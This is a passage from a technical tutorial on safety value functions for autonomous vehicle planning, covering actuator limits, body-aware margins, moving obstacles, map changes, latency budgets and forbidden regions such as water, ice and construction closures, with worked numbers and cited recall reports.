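For example, Sahin and colleagues include the steering angle and the commanded drive or brake force, because neither can change instantly. Braking force is limited to 14.1 kN and can change by 12.8 kN per second, so full braking takes 1.1 seconds to build up. At 15 m/s this adds about 8 m to the stopping distance, so a model with instant brakes would put the border that much too close to the obstacle.

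Grip barely changes during a single manoeuvre on a uniform road, so the model can treat it as a fixed input instead of predicting it as a state. On a grid, it still adds as much computation as another state variable. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grids at six dimensions, which leaves little room for grip, so the racing studies use networks.

The margin needs the same care. Sahin and colleagues measure the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the track edge, so nearly half the car can be outside while the margin is still positive. On a road, the margin should include the body. For a lane of half-width $w$ and a car of length $L$ and width $W$, with its centre a distance $e$ from the middle of the lane and its heading off by an angle $\varphi$, it is

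$$\ell = w - |e| - \tfrac{W}{2}\cos\varphi - \tfrac{L}{2}\sin|\varphi|$$

A car 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side when it points straight ahead, but only 40 cm when it is at an angle of 10 degrees. Avoiding other vehicles requires a separate margin, such as the gap between the rectangles that represent the vehicles.

### Moving obstacles

A planner that copies the current positions of other cars into a fixed map can be badly wrong. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s behind one that drives at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The gap it needs depends on what the car ahead will do:

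| Car ahead | Gap needed | With a 0.5 s reaction delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still, as in a fixed map | 40 m | 50 m |
| Keeps its speed | 10 m | 15 m |
| Brakes fully at once | 30 m | 40 m |

At a gap of 35 m and with no delay, the fixed map classifies the car as doomed, although the car is safe even in the worst case. For an oncoming car, the fixed map makes the opposite error and classifies unsafe states as safe.

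If a forecast of the obstacle's path is available, the margin can depend on time as well as on the state:

$$U(s,t)=\min\Big\{\ell(s,t),\ \max_a U\big(f(s,a),\,t+1\big)\Big\}$$

Xu and colleagues suggest the same extension for their method, with the obstacle's path as a boundary condition that changes over time, but they have not tested it. On a grid, a forecast of five seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds multiplies the number of stored values by 50. The accuracy of the forecast also limits the accuracy of the result. If a pedestrian may walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, the region to avoid has a radius of 3 m after two seconds.

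The alternative is to include the other vehicle's relative position and velocity in the state and treat its actions as a disturbance. This needs no forecast and remains valid wherever the two vehicles meet. Jiang and colleagues already use relative position, so a moving obstacle would add two velocities to their six variables, but they leave this to future work.

Avoidance alone can leave a vehicle stuck behind a slower one. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters in 1,000 simulated races each against a moving opponent. A filter that only avoided collisions kept 98.2% of races safe but produced only one overtake per race. A filter that also aimed for the lead, without checking whether the car could stay there safely, produced 3.6 overtakes per race but kept only 56.8% of races safe. The third filter, which added the requirement to stay in the lead safely, produced 9.6 overtakes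 per race and kept 98.0% of races safe.

### When the map changes

Xu and colleagues propose starting the new calculation from the previous value function when the map or the goal changes, since most of the map stays the same. For a discounted task value, the starting point only affects the speed of the calculation.

An undiscounted safety value needs more care when obstacles change. When a new obstacle appears, the old values are too high, and repeated sweeps correct them. Values left over from an obstacle that has disappeared are too low and may never recover, because they can be one of the recursion's false solutions. For example, if someone removes an obstacle 1 m from the parked robot in the earlier example, the robot's value can stay at 1 instead of rising to 5. This error is on the safe side, but over a long day of people walking past, it can block a corridor. The planner should therefore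 reset the values to the new margin whenever it deletes an obstacle.

Recent work avoids the recalculation by making the map an input to the function. Sahin and colleagues give their network the track edges for the next 254 m, and Feng and colleagues give theirs a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image that covers more ground at higher speeds. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, a network not trained on any of the 11 test tracks had no violations on them. It averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s for networks trained on each track.

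The network's view ahead must cover the distance the car can travel during the prediction. Sahin and colleagues compute safety over 12 seconds, so their 254 m view is long enough only up to about 21 m/s, just above the real car's top speed in the tests. Their network was trained for speeds up to 50.8 m/s, at which the car covers 254 m in five seconds. A designer should lengthen the view before using such a function on a faster road.

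### The computing budget

Looking up values in a finished value function takes little time. Sahin and colleagues' filter compares 129 possible commands in one pass through the network, on a desktop-class graphics card in the car. Building the map usually takes longer. In *TravSUITE* (2026), a laptop on board a full-size off-road vehicle updated the terrain map about five times a second.

Each delay uses up distance, which the designer can add to the margin in the same way as a reaction time:

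| Speed | 50 ms delay | 200 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 7.5 cm | 30 cm |
| 10 m/s | 50 cm | 2 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 m | 4 m |

The remote-controlled car had a total delay of about 50 ms, partly because it received its commands over Wi-Fi. Feng and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a larger disturbance. That worked at 1.5 m/s, where the delay caused an error of 7.5 cm. At 20 m/s it is better to predict where the car will be when the command arrives and evaluate the safety value there.

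If the full calculation takes minutes, it can't run again each time a person steps into the path. In that case, a slower planner can supply the route, while a fast filter based on the braking border or a trained network responds to anything that appears between the planner's updates.

### Regions that are forbidden but not solid

A laser scanner measures surfaces, some of which a vehicle can drive through. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports tests with real vehicles in five settings, with three trials per method in each. A planner that used only the shape of the terrain failed wherever it had to drive through tall, passable vegetation, and a method that had learned from experience failed wherever there were solid obstacles.

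*Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that some terrain is dangerous at moderate speed but safe at lower or higher speeds. A margin of the form $v_{\max}-v$ cannot describe this, so the margin must depend on position and speed together.

A learned task value may be more suitable than a hard border when ground changes gradually from rough to impassable. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses a learned value to guide a planner that samples many action sequences. The guided planner completed 55 of 64 test routes, compared with 35 for the same kind of planner without the learned value. Some runs still got stuck on steep slopes and rocks, which belong in a failure set.

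A car may be allowed to drive on ice, but ice changes how the car moves and so enlarges the doomed region around other things. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² on dry road needs 22.5 m to stop. If the road is icy from 5 to 15 m ahead and the car can brake at only 1 m/s² there, it needs 30.5 m. With a wall 25 m ahead, the ice makes the car doomed even though the obstacle map hasn't changed. The grip in the motion model therefore has to depend on position.

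Deep water can be a true forbidden region. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, May 2026), Waymo reported that its driverless taxis might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Whatever the cause, the recall raises the question of how a planner should represent water. If water only adds a penalty, crossing it can be optimal when the detour is long enough, whereas putting impassable water in the failure set requires the car to stop.

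A closed lane may look like ordinary road apart from signs and cones. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said this caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). California barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the state as citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and adds that a car's apparent attempt to get round a police traffic break also contributed.

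These reports don't establish why the cars entered in November. For earlier cases in Phoenix, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". The defect description quoted by The Washington Times (2026) gives two possible causes: failing to recognise the zone, and giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

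However the value function encodes unsafe regions, the planner can't reliably avoid one that the car fails to recognise. If the sensors miss one closure in 100 and nothing else stops the car, it will enter about 1% of closures, even if it plans perfectly on the map it receives. The car also has to recognise the closure early enough to stop. At 30 m/s, with half a second of delay and 5 m/s² of braking, it needs 105 m, measured from the point where the software labels the lane as closed, not from where the sensors first detect the cones.

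Conflicting hazards need an explicit order of priority. If a car can avoid a closed lane only by hitting a truck, the combined margin is negative whatever the car does, and which rule it breaks may depend on the units of the two margins. The designer can instead compute a separate safety value for each hazard and decide in advance which hazard takes priority. Entering the closed lane may not be the lesser harm, because people may be working there.

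Some forbidden regions appear around a vehicle that is already driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary emergency zones that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside. As in the earlier speed-limit example, the worst-case margin does not reward leaving, and an absorbing failure set treats leaving as impossible. Once the car is inside, the planner should switch to minimizing the total time spent there, while still forbidding collisions.
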